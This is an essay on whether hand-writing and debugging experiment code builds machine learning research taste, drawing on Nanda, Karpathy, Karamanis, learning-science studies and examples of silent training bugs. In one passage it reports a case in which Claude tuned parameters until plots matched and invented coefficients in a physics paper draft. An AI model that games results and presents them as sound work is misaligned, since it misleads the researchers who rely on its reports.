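# Whether writing and debugging experiment code is what builds machine learning research taste

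## What is research taste, and why is there a dispute about code?

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to make decisions that have no ready answer, such as which problem to choose or whether an odd bump in a graph deserves another day of work. People in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, talk about taste a great deal, partly because it seems to separate experienced researchers from beginners. Until recently, most beginners picked it up by writing the code for their experiments, running it, and trying to find out why it didn't work. AI systems now do much of that work, and researchers disagree about whether beginners who hand it over will still acquire taste, or might even acquire it sooner.

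Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors newcomers to that field, defines research taste as all the intuitions and judgment that a researcher brings to open-ended decisions at any stage of a project. This is broader than the common usage, which covers only picking good problems. On Nanda's definition, designing an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses also takes taste, as does seeing which single claim a messy set of findings supports. He grants that talent plays a part but thinks people mostly learn taste.

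Nanda divides taste into four ingredients. Intuition is the fast gut reaction that an idea looks promising or an explanation is too simple. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how the systems under study work, which techniques exist and what each can show. A researcher can reason from it step by step and use it to support or overrule a gut reaction. The strategic picture is knowing what the field has already tried, which questions remain open and which answers would matter. The last ingredient, conviction, is the confidence to carry on when experiments fail. It differs a little from the other three because a person can have plenty of it and be wrong, and Nanda warns that researchers generally reach conviction long before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. He recommends writing down a prediction, pursuing the exciting idea and seeing how it turns out.

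To explain why taste takes so long to learn, Nanda compares a beginner's intuition with a neural network at the start of training. The network's settings are roughly random at first, and training adjusts them slightly each time it corrects a guess, over a very large number of examples. A beginner also starts with poor intuitions and needs many varied examples, but research supplies few of them. Nanda suggests two ways around this shortage. The first is to get more data, above all from a mentor, who can directly provide answers that a beginner working alone would have to find by slow trial and error. Published papers also help, but they are a skewed sample because failures are seldom published. The second is to learn more from each example, for instance by predicting a mentor's advice before hearing it or working out afterwards why an experiment failed.

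How fast a person learns also depends on how soon they get feedback, which differs between parts of taste. Tactical taste is judgment about single experiments and results, and feedback on it comes within minutes to days. Strategic taste is judgment about which problems and directions to pursue, and feedback on it takes months or years.

### One small project, decision by decision

A small example shows how the two kinds mix. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and it recomputes that list at each of its many layers. Researchers call these numbers activations. A linear probe is a simple test of whether the activations at one layer carry information about some concept. If **a** is the list of activations, the probe multiplies each number in it by a weight from a list **w**,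 adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

The researcher takes sentences with known labels and adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then tests the fitted **w** and *b* on sentences that were not used in the fitting.

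Suppose a junior researcher wants to know whether a linear probe can detect false statements. The project might take a week, and it requires judgment at seven points.

1. *Is the question worth a week?* A working probe might help to catch a model that lies. It might also repeat what others have done. This is a strategic decision, and the researcher may not know for a year whether it was a good one.
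2. *Which statements should go in?* "Paris is in Japan" is false, but it is also an unusual string of words, and a probe fitted to such sentences could end up detecting unusual text. Somebody has to see this coming and add popular misconceptions, which are false and yet common. Tactical; a second data set gives the answer within a day.
3. *Where should the probe read the activations?* The last word is a sensible first choice, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Tactical, and cheap to get wrong, since trying every layer takes minutes.
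4. *What should the score be compared with?* If half the statements are false, blind guessing already scores 50%. A classifier that sees only the words, without any activations, sets a higher and fairer bar. Tactical.
5. *Is the number believable?* Say the probe scores 97%. That could be a discovery. It could also mean that near-copies of the training sentences slipped into the test, or that the code contains a silent bug, an error that leaves the program running and yields plausible but wrong results. Tactical, and probably the decision on which most depends.
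6. *Which oddity deserves a closer look?* Perhaps the score collapses on sentences containing "not". With thirty such sentences this may be noise, or it may be the most interesting thing in the project. Tactical; a larger sample will tell.
7. *Go on or stop?* A probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses. To find out, the researcher would have to alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change, which could take another month. Strategic again.

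A week like this gives the junior several lessons in tactical taste but hardly any in strategic taste, because the junior won't find out whether the first and last decisions were good until long after the project has ended. Nanda therefore advises beginners to rely on mentors for direction and first get good at the things with quick feedback, including coding, running experiments and analyzing data.

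Some of what guides these decisions is easy to write down. A student who reads the warning about unusual strings of words, for example, can apply it right away. Other parts are tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words. Nanda describes his own reactions as excitement, boredom and flinching away from messiness. When a hypothesis he would like to believe rests on a weak experiment, he feels a kind of instability and looks for its source before he can name the flaw. A mentor cannot teach that reaction as a rule. The student has to develop it through experience, and the dispute about code is largely about which kind of experience produces it.

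### Who writes the code now

Implementation, which means writing, running and debugging the experiment's code, comes between the seven decisions. For the probe, the code has to load the model, feed in the statements, capture the activations at the right layer and word, keep each list of activations with its label, fit the probe and draw the graph. An expert might write this in an afternoon, but a beginner could easily spend most of the week on it, much of that time on errors with no evident connection to truth or falsehood.

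A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and repairs code over many steps with little human input. With one, the junior can describe the probe experiment in a paragraph and may have a graph within a few hours. Having an AI system do the implementation instead of doing it oneself is called delegation, and it goes well beyond the help that earlier tools gave. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how people copied short snippets out of chatbots from 2023, agents edited whole files from 2025, and by 2026 agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work on to other agents.

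According to the same publication, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure leaves out much experiment code, which never enters the company's shared production software. The only figure Anthropic cites that includes scripts and experimental code is a public estimate by its leadership of 90% or more. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic told investors, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing.

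OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published no comparable share, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI also reports that attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. This bears directly on how juniors learn, because many researchers apparently now take a broken experiment to an agent first.

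All these figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding agents. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define "contribution" in its filing and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that the fraction depends on whether one counts code such as throwaway scripts, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in speed. Even if the figures are inexact, they show that a junior at one of these companies can now leave most of the typing, and a good part of the debugging, to a machine.

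AI agents still need human help and supervision. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The company found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

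### The two views

People who hold the implementation view think researchers develop taste by implementing experiments themselves. Someone who has written every step of the probe experiment knows the many ways a score of 97% can come about, has probably been misled by one or two of them, and is therefore suspicious of the next good-looking graph. On this view, debugging teaches researchers how the parts of an experiment depend on one another, and this knowledge is mostly tacit, so they can't get it from reading a finished report. Proponents therefore expect a junior researcher who delegates implementation to get more results but become worse at judging them.

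People who hold the iteration view think that researchers develop taste by seeing many experimental results, whoever writes the code. They learn by repeatedly forming a question, running an experiment, reading the result and revising their beliefs. A junior who writes everything by hand may complete one such cycle a week, but with a coding agent might complete one or more a day. Each cycle requires the decisions about data, comparisons and oddities that make up taste, whereas fixing a mismatched file format teaches little about research. On this view, if juniors are slow to develop taste because they see too few examples, coding agents help, and requiring juniors to write their own code delays them for little or no gain.

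Both camps can cite Nanda's comparison with a network. Supporters of the iteration view rely on his advice to get more data, and supporters of the implementation view on his advice to learn more from each item. His text doesn't settle the dispute. He lists debugging among the activities with short feedback loops, which leaves open whether practice at debugging improves the rest of a person's judgment or only their debugging.

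### Why alignment research has a stake

The question matters to anyone who trains researchers, but especially in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. AI companies plan to automate much of this research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment work. If AI development becomes fully automated, Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort into oversight, validation and verification. The people who do that work will include today's junior researchers, many of whom are learning to do research while AI agents write the code.

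An experiment from April 2026 gives an idea of what they would have to check. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result then failed to carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Someone had to ask whether it would, and a reader who took the 97% at face value would have overestimated how well weak supervisors work. In alignment, that mistake could lead a company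 to trust a system it should not trust.

AI systems may also acquire taste, in which case training juniors would matter less. Anthropic tested this on real research sessions by asking models for the next step and having another Claude model judge the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time at 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, but the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time at 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. The company still thinks humans have an advantage in taste, including in judging "which results to trust".

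Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment relative to implementation and technical expertise, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The junior share of technical hires there fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, although total technical hiring grew. So newcomers have to show judgment earlier, just as the usual way of acquiring it is going out of use. If the implementation view is right, a field that lets its juniors delegate their coding will be short of researchers with good judgment in a few years, when it most needs them. But if the iteration view is right, mentors who insist on hand-written code are using up time that alignment research may not have.

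## How is writing and debugging code supposed to teach research judgment?

The claim that struggling with broken experiments teaches judgment is too vague to test. People who hold the implementation view have at least five kinds of lesson in mind, and a junior researcher might need to write code to learn some of them but not others.

### Five lessons from the code

Writing code can expose a wrong belief that the junior didn't know they held. Suppose the junior with the linear probe thinks a language model represents a whole sentence as a single list of numbers. The probe code expects one list of 4,096 numbers, but the model returns one for each of the sentence's nine words, and the program stops with an error about mismatched sizes. To fix it, the junior has to find out how the model represents a sentence and then choose which of the nine lists to read, which is a research decision. A coding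 agent would probably use the last list, and the junior would still hold the wrong belief.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that building something from scratch forces people to face gaps in their understanding they didn't know they had. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code covering every step of building a simple chatbot. He advised learners to keep it open on one monitor and write their own version on the other, looking at the original as often as they liked but never copying and pasting.

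Junior researchers learn the quirks of their data by handling it. While fixing the code that loads a set of true and false statements, one might open the file and notice that every false statement lacks a full stop. A probe could score 97% on this data by detecting punctuation, and no error message would appear. But the coding itself probably doesn't matter much here, because a junior researcher who delegates it could still make a habit of opening the file and reading fifty lines.

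Coding a method also reveals choices that papers leave out. A paper may report only that a linear probe was fitted at layer 15. Someone reproducing the work has to decide whether to rescale the activations and how strongly to penalize large weights, and has to consider how layer 15 might have been chosen. If the researchers tried thirty layers and kept the one with the best test score, that score is probably too high, because the best of thirty noisy scores is partly luck. A junior researcher who has had to choose a layer will check how the choice was made in other papers. The machine learning blogger skj092 argues similarly for implementing papers by hand, saying that people seldom know exactly what they want at the start and find out what matters by working through the process.

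A junior researcher who uses a coding agent may not notice that there was a design choice to make. Karpathy had written his own routine in nanochat for combining the gradients computed by several processors. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard component instead. He knew why he didn't want it, but a beginner would probably have accepted it.

Repeated failure teaches what a wrong result looks like. A probe that finds nothing does about as well as blind guessing, but its score varies from layer to layer, perhaps 48%, then 53%, then 51%. A score of exactly 50.0% at every layer is more suspicious. It usually means the program is giving the same answer to every statement, for instance because a bug gave all the training statements the same label. Only the varying scores are evidence about the language model. Someone who has had this bug before may recognize it in seconds, which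 matters most when the bug raises no error.

Finally, writing and running experiments teaches how much computation each kind requires. A language model computes all its layers whenever it processes a statement, so fitting a probe at each of 32 layers on 1,000 statements takes only 1,000 runs. Testing whether the model uses the information means altering the activations at each layer in a separate run, which takes 32,000 runs for the same layers and statements. A junior researcher who has written both programs knows that the second experiment needs a stronger justification.

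Writing code can also teach judgment about whole research directions. Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 neural network for recognizing handwritten digits. Using algorithms from the next 33 years, he quickly halved its error rate, but going further took ten times the data and much longer training. He concluded that progress had depended on improving everything at once, a conclusion that helps researchers decide what to work on next.

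### Alice and Bob

The astrophysicist Minas Karamanis (2026), in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, argues for the implementation view by imagining two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. A new professor gives each of them a project. The professor could finish either one in a month or two but expects the students to need a year, since the purpose is to produce a scientist and the paper is only a means. Alice gets stuck on a coordinate system. Bob misreads a sign convention and spends two weeks chasing a factor-of-two error. By summer each has written a sound, unremarkable paper, and a journal accepts both after minor revisions.

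Alice did the work herself, reading with a pencil in hand and often getting confused. Bob had an AI agent summarize the papers, explain the statistics, debug the code and write the manuscript. His weekly reports sounded like hers, and a hiring committee would count the same output for both. But Alice can now follow an unfamiliar paper, write the central statistical function from scratch and see that a plot has the wrong normalization before she checks, while Bob, without the agent, is still at the level of a first-year student.

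Karamanis supports the story with a real case. The physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through a theoretical calculation and got a publishable paper in two weeks, work he would have expected to take a year. Claude had produced a complete, professional-looking draft in three days, but it was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters until the plots matched and had invented coefficients. Schwartz caught this because he knew what the answer should look like, and he distrusted one logarithmic term because he had spent years working out similar terms by hand. Karamanis concludes that Bob, in Schwartz's place, would have put his name on a wrong paper. He doesn't expect better models to change this, because someone will still have to know which checks to demand.

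He uses the tools himself and isn't against them. He thinks his experienced colleagues use agents safely because they learned the work first and can explain every choice in the code. He also doesn't blame Bob, who faces a job market that rewards publishing many papers.

Karamanis argues that students can't keep the instructive struggle and hand over the rest, because nobody can separate the two beforehand and "the boring parts and the important parts are tangled together". A researcher may realize only three years later, while working on a different problem, that they learned something fundamental from an afternoon of debugging.

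This argument is persuasive for bugs whose cause nobody yet knows. A factor-of-two error could be a typo or a misunderstanding of the physics, and the student has to find the cause to know which. But Karamanis is happy for people who know what they want to say to ask an AI system for a forgotten plotting keyword or a citation format, so he can evidently tell in advance that some struggles are useless.

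The story is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Karamanis chose its ending and Bob delegates far more than implementation. A student who has an agent read papers and write the manuscript for him might learn little even if he debugged every line himself. Bob also finishes only one project, like Alice, whereas supporters of the iteration view would expect him to spend the time he saved running many more experiments. Karamanis mentions that an agent might let a student write three papers instead of one, but he treats this only as a career temptation and doesn't consider what the student might learn from the other two.

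### When the supervisor delegates

Juniors can lose this practice even if they don't use agents themselves. The sociologist Tony Zhang Huiquan and a collaborator argue this in a letter to *Nature*, "AI agents in research: when productivity comes at the cost of apprenticeship". They drew on their own experience with agents, according to the University of Macau's *UM scholar publishes correspondence in Nature to address apprenticeship in AI era* (2026). They say that when senior scientists give agents the basic tasks that juniors used to do, groups meet less often and students miss the decisions, troubleshooting and instrument calibration through which they acquire tacit knowledge. They recommend that mentors and students learn the tools together and that laboratories set aside some work for students to learn on.

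The research institute Data & Society describes a related loss in *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026). When a professor tries out an idea on an AI system instead of with a student, the professor gets an answer in minutes, but the student misses a chance to see how a vague idea becomes a research problem. That would harm strategic taste, which junior researchers have few other ways to practice. In both accounts, however, much of what the student loses is time with a mentor, which writing code alone would not replace. Call, Sanchez-Lanier and colleagues also consider mentoring important, but they argue in *Towards a research renaissance* (2026) that, with careful mentors, AI can lower technical barriers and bring early-career researchers into scientific inquiry sooner.

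Karpathy's practice has changed since he gave his advice. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that within three months he switched to agents for most of his coding, and that he finds he is slowly losing his ability to write code by hand. This doesn't contradict what he told learners, since he had built his understanding long before. But he also remarks that writing code and reviewing it are different abilities. If so, defenders of the implementation view would need to explain how writing code teaches judgment, because judging a result is closer to reviewing, and practice at writing might mostly improve writing.

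### Evidence that difficulty helps

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people learn more when learning is harder, and they have repeatedly found that people remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. This is called the generation effect. In an example from Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007), learners who have to supply the second word of the pair "Fruit–banana" later recall it better than learners who see both words. Bertsch and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 445 measurements from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average learner who generated the material would score higher than about 65% of those who read it.

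The effect suggests that a junior who writes a training program will remember more of it than one who reads the agent's version. But the junior could remember the program and still not know when to distrust its output. Researchers have often studied the effect with word tasks of this kind (Schindler, 2023), which are very different from working out why a probe failed.

Robert Bjork's broader idea of desirable difficulties covers obstacles that slow learners down during practice but improve what they retain, such as spreading practice over several days or recalling an answer instead of looking it up. Bjork writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) that having to produce a procedure helps only learners whose knowledge and available cues equip them to succeed, and that otherwise the difficulty is undesirable. A junior who knows roughly how a model stores activations may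 learn a lot from the error about mismatched sizes, but one who has never heard of activations will probably try random changes until the message disappears.

Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, add that learners and teachers both misjudge how much is being learned, and that effective methods often go against their intuitions. A junior researcher's feeling of having learned a lot with an agent and a senior researcher's fond memory of debugging are therefore both poor evidence of how much they learned.

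The research closest to the implementation view is on productive failure, a method developed by Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich. Students first attempt a problem they haven't been taught to solve, and they usually fail. A teacher then uses their attempts to explain the correct concept. This second step is essential because students may never discover the concept on their own. According to *Productive Failure* (2023), combining exploration with explicit teaching reduces that risk. In the probe project, a junior might propose three ways to check whether the probe detects falsehood or merely odd wording, and a mentor would then show what each one misses.

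Tanmay Sinha and Kapur tested the order of the two steps in a meta-analysis of 53 studies with 166 comparisons, which the World Economic Forum (2021) has summarized for general readers. In each comparison one group tried problems before instruction and the other received instruction first. They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

where *M*₁ is the average score of the group that began with problems, *M*₂ that of the group that began with instruction, and *SD* the spread of scores within the groups. For understanding concepts and applying them to new problems, *g* was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. For carrying out procedures it was −0.03, which is effectively zero. Sinha told Tech & Learning that a student who only has to compute a standard deviation does as well with instruction first, while a student who has to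 understand the steps or use them elsewhere does better starting with the problem.

The benefit was larger when students worked in groups, when they produced several solutions and when the teacher built on those solutions. For children in the second to fifth grades, the average slightly favored instruction first. The same was true of general skills such as changing one variable at a time in an experiment, which matters here because designing a fair comparison is a large part of research taste. One explanation Sinha and Kapur offer is that students practicing such skills often get no signal that they have failed, so they can't learn from the failure. A junior researcher whose flawed experiment produces a good-looking graph gets no such signal either.

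Sinha and Kapur also estimate a true effect of 0.87 after allowing for publication bias, but 0.36 is the safer figure because their method relies on the statistically significant results and can overestimate the effect when it varies between studies. The main result also calls for caution because Kapur was evaluating his own teaching method, most of the comparisons covered mathematics or physics, and few involved postgraduates or professionals. The most important limitation is that both groups solved problems and received instruction, only in a different order. None of the studies tested what happens when a machine solves the problem for the student.

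### Evidence that difficulty gets in the way

Cognitive load theory, developed by the educational psychologist John Sweller, gives reason to expect that much struggle with code is wasted. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Experts get around this limit by storing familiar patterns in long-term memory and treating each one as a single item. Beginners have few such patterns, so they search for a solution by trial and error, which can take so much attention that they learn little about the structure of the problem even when they solve it.

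The theory distinguishes the load that comes from the subject itself from extraneous load, which comes from how the learner encounters it. In the probe project, the link between activations and truth is hard in itself, while a conflict between two versions of a software library adds extraneous load. A junior who spends a day fixing the conflict may learn something about installing software, but won't make any decisions about data, comparisons or evidence. On this theory, the day is worse than a neutral delay if the junior also has to keep the experiment in mind, because the two tasks compete for the same limited attention.

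Sweller and others found support for the theory in the worked-example effect. Beginners who study fully worked solutions often do better on later problems than beginners who spend the same time solving equivalent problems themselves. Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark concluded more generally in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that beginners need explicit instruction, and that leaving them to discover things makes learning slower and more prone to error. Karamanis writes that reading the solutions and nodding along is not understanding. He may be right about passive readers, but the worked-example effect is evidence against the stronger idea that beginners always have to attempt the problem first.

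A worked example in machine learning might be a mentor's annotated probe experiment, with the reason for each comparison and a note on the first version that failed. An agent could write something similar in minutes. An unexplained graph or 600 lines of unread code would not count as a worked example. Learners studied the steps in the experiments that support the worked-example effect, so those experiments are not evidence that junior researchers learn from delegating work and seeing only the result.

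The advantage of worked examples also shrinks as learners gain knowledge and can eventually reverse, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Someone who has fitted twenty probes gains little from another annotated example and would learn more by designing the next experiment unaided. But Sinha and Kapur cite work by Ashman and colleagues (2020) suggesting that starting with problems may help less as the material becomes more complex. Machine learning experiments have many interacting parts, so this is a reason to doubt that beginners should start by building everything themselves.

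Technical struggle can crowd out the subject a researcher wants to study. Data & Society describes an ecology student who studies how groups of fish behave around coral reefs. She tracks them with computer vision, which works unevenly on underwater footage, and her project keeps drifting from studying the fish to improving the software. "I am an ecologist and I want to be an ecologist," she said. The time spent on the software might have been excellent training for a computer vision student.

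### Which struggles are worth keeping

The two bodies of research differ on whether beginners should start a new concept with a problem or an explanation, but they overlap on much of what matters to a junior researcher with a broken experiment. Both give reasons to doubt the value of struggle when the learner lacks the knowledge it requires, and both include explanation as part of the learning. Neither gives reason to think that a longer search is better in itself.

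The research therefore supports struggling with the content of the experiment, provided the person knows enough to make a serious attempt and then finds out what was wrong with it. Examples include working out why the model returned nine lists, proposing a fair comparison before a mentor criticizes it, and explaining a score of exactly 50.0%. The support is much weaker for hours spent on syntax, file formats and installation, except for people who need those skills for their own sake. Bob's two weeks with the sign convention fall somewhere in between. He may have learned to check conventions, but a supervisor who looked at his work on the second day could probably have taught him that then.

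All of this is inferred from experiments on simpler tasks. They measured memory for words, problem-solving and understanding of school and university subjects, mostly soon after short lessons, and none measured research taste. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* finds the same gap in the wider argument over AI in science, where traditionalists rely on educational research and expert opinion, their opponents rely on productivity figures, and neither side has direct evidence about working scientists.

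## Why can a broken machine learning experiment look like a working one?

A junior researcher can learn from a failed experiment only after finding out that it failed. In most programming, this happens quickly. If a payroll program receives a name where it needs a number, it stops with an error message, and if it gets a wage wrong, someone can work out the right figure by hand and compare. Code that trains a neural network often runs to the end despite a bug, and there is often no known correct result to compare with its output. The bug may make the model work slightly worse than it should, or make its score slightly higher than its real performance. Much of the case for the implementation view depends on these silent bugs, because its supporters think people learn to suspect them by being misled by them.

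### How training hides a mistake

Training adjusts a network's settings, called weights, one batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and works out how fast the loss would change with each weight. This rate of change is the gradient, *g*, and the program uses it to move each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

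*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

The optimizer makes the updates, and the learning rate, *η*, sets the step size. The optimizer lowers whatever loss the program computes, even when the program computes the wrong thing, and it often compensates for part of the error.

A bug in the code for the linear probe might divide one of the activations by 10. If the right weight for that activation was 2, fitting the probe can produce a weight of 20 instead, which leaves the product unchanged. But researchers usually add a penalty for large weights. If the penalty grows with the square of the weight, it is a hundred times as large for 20 as for 2, so the fitted weight ends up somewhere in between and the probe makes too little use of that activation. The score might fall from 91% to 90%, with no error message.

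Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes two bugs that a network can learn to work around. Programmers often add mirror images of their pictures to the training data. If they forget to swap the labels "left" and "right" on the mirrored copies, the network can still do well, because it can learn to recognize a mirrored picture and reverse its answer. In the other bug, which Karpathy has seen several times, the code mixes information between the examples in a batch, and the network learns to ignore the information from other examples. He writes that a misconfigured network throws an error only if the programmer is lucky, and that most of the time it will train but "silently work a bit worse".

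*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), which presents a tool for finding such bugs, describes another example. A programmer creates the optimizer and then replaces the network's last layer to suit a new task. The optimizer still refers to the old layer, so the new one keeps its random starting weights throughout training. The loss still falls because the earlier layers can learn to produce activations that the random layer turns into reasonable answers.

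The researcher also can't look up the correct score, because the experiment is usually meant to find it. If theory said that a probe for false statements should reach 94%, a score of 90% would suggest a bug. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, point out that without such a reference, researchers can't use accuracy to distinguish a clean training program from a faulty one. A single wrong answer from the model doesn't reveal a bug either, because a correctly trained model also gets some answers wrong.

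Random variation hides small losses in accuracy even when there is an earlier score to compare with. If a probe's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 1,000 test statements has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. If a bug lowers the true accuracy to 89%, the difference between the two versions' scores on separate sets of 1,000 statements has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the loss itself. Each test would need roughly 7,500 statements for a one-point loss to equal two standard errors. Testing both versions on the same statements helps, but training a neural network adds variation because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random.

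Researchers can reduce this variation, but not eliminate it, by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for one of the most widely used machine learning libraries, states that identical seeds may still give different results on different versions, platforms or processors. A small change in a score after an update could therefore come from a new bug or from this remaining variation.

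These difficulties are worse when many processors train one large model together. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, compared a correct program with one whose code for splitting the model across processors looked up the wrong representations for some words. The two loss curves took 4,000 training steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3%, and developers commonly allow a discrepancy of a few percent before they suspect a bug.

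### From the data to the final graph

Silent bugs can enter an experiment at any stage, and the stage affects whether the result comes out too low or too high.

The best-known data error is leakage, in which test examples or close copies of them end up in the training data. Karpathy once found duplicate examples in a data set by scanning through it. Leakage inflates scores and can reverse a comparison between two methods. Suppose a researcher compares two probes for detecting false statements, and 400 of the 1,000 test statements have near-copies in the training data. The simple probe gets 80% of the new statements right and 90% of the copied ones, which makes 84% overall. The more complicated probe gets only 78% of the new statements right but has memorized all the copied ones, so it scores 86.8% overall. The researcher concludes that the complicated probe detects falsehood better, although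 it does worse on the new statements, which are the only ones that test this.

Duplicated random seeds are a subtler data error. To save time, a program may start several worker processes that each load pictures and alter them at random, for instance by cropping them. PyTorch's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, warns that the workers may all receive the same seed for NumPy, a separate library that many people use for random numbers. Four workers would then choose the same crops in the same order, and the training data would vary far less than the researcher intended. The model would still train, though it would probably generalize a little less well.

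Tanel Pärnamaa examined thousands of public code repositories and reported that the vast majority of those at risk had this problem. The blog post *The quest for PRNG* defends the behavior as a feature, not a bug. Both positions are reasonable, since the library did what its documentation said but many users got something they didn't want. An experiment can therefore contain a silent bug even if every component works as designed.

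Errors can also occur where the code passes text to a model. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Suppose a junior researcher wants to know whether some extra training has made a model less willing to refuse dangerous requests. The original model, tested with its template, refuses 95 requests out of 100. The retrained model refuses only 60, but the researcher's script sent it the requests without the template. Without the markers, a model may treat a request as the start of a document and continue it rather than respond to it. With the template, the retrained model might refuse 93, which would mean that the missing template caused most of the apparent drop in refusals.

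Many models are also meant to receive a special start token, a marker before the first word of any text. Leaving it out gives the model a kind of input it rarely or never had in training, and can also shift everything by one position. With the marker present, the fifth item of each text is the fourth word. If the junior fits a probe on that item but the test code omits the marker, the code applies the probe to the fifth word instead, and the probe still returns a probability for every statement.

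Some errors are in the model's published code. When Gwardys ran his tool on widely used models, he found that one version of the image classifier GCViT had a bug that made its prediction for a picture depend on the other pictures in the batch. He also found language models that did not apply their attention mask, which marks which positions hold real text and which hold filler. A junior researcher using such a model could get different answers to the same question by changing the batch, but would have no obvious reason to test for this.

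Karpathy mentions a bug in the training loop where people mean to limit the size of the gradients but limit the loss instead. Say the program caps every example's loss at 5. An example with a loss of 8 counts as 5, and would still count as 5 if the network did slightly better on it. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from the examples it does worst on.

Evaluation errors often involve the baseline, the score that a new method has to beat. Suppose researchers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, to make a model better at mathematics. It solves 50% of the test problems before training and 66% after. But the first test cut off long answers and used a prompt that the model handles badly. With suitable settings, the original model solves 64%, so the gain is 2 points instead of 16, and most of the apparent improvement may have come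 from learning to give short answers in the expected form. Similarly, if researchers try twenty learning rates for their own method and only one for the baseline, their method may score higher just because they tuned it more.

The analysis can go wrong after all the experiments have run correctly. Suppose an old method scores 78% in each of five runs. A new method also gets five runs. Three score 81%, 82% and 83%, but in the other two the weights grow out of control and the program records no valid number. Some common averaging functions skip missing values, so the new method's average is 82%. If the researcher instead scores the two failed runs at 50%, the accuracy of blind guessing, the average is 69.2%, which is below the old method's.

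### The gradient-accumulation error of October 2024

One silent bug in the training loop affected widely used libraries. It involved gradient accumulation, a way to save memory. A program that can't fit a large batch into memory splits it into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each in turn, adds the gradients up and only then updates the weights. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for its transformers library, gives the example of four micro-batches of 8, which together act like a batch of 32. Apart from rounding errors, the result should be the same as processing all 32 examples at once.

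Language models have a loss for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word that they predict. If micro-batch *i* contains *n*ᵢ tokens and their mean loss is *m*ᵢ, the correct loss for the whole batch is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens:

*L* = Σ *n*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

Take one micro-batch of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another of 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. Then

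*L* = (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / (10 + 90) = 110 / 100 = 1.1

The faulty code computed the mean within each micro-batch and then averaged the means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

This error affects training as well as the displayed loss. In the correct calculation, each token has a weight of 1/100. In the faulty one, a token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/20 and a token in the long one 1/180, so the first counts nine times as much. The program computes its gradients from this loss, so the model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

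The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

faulty loss − correct loss = −Cov(*n*, *m*) / *n̄*

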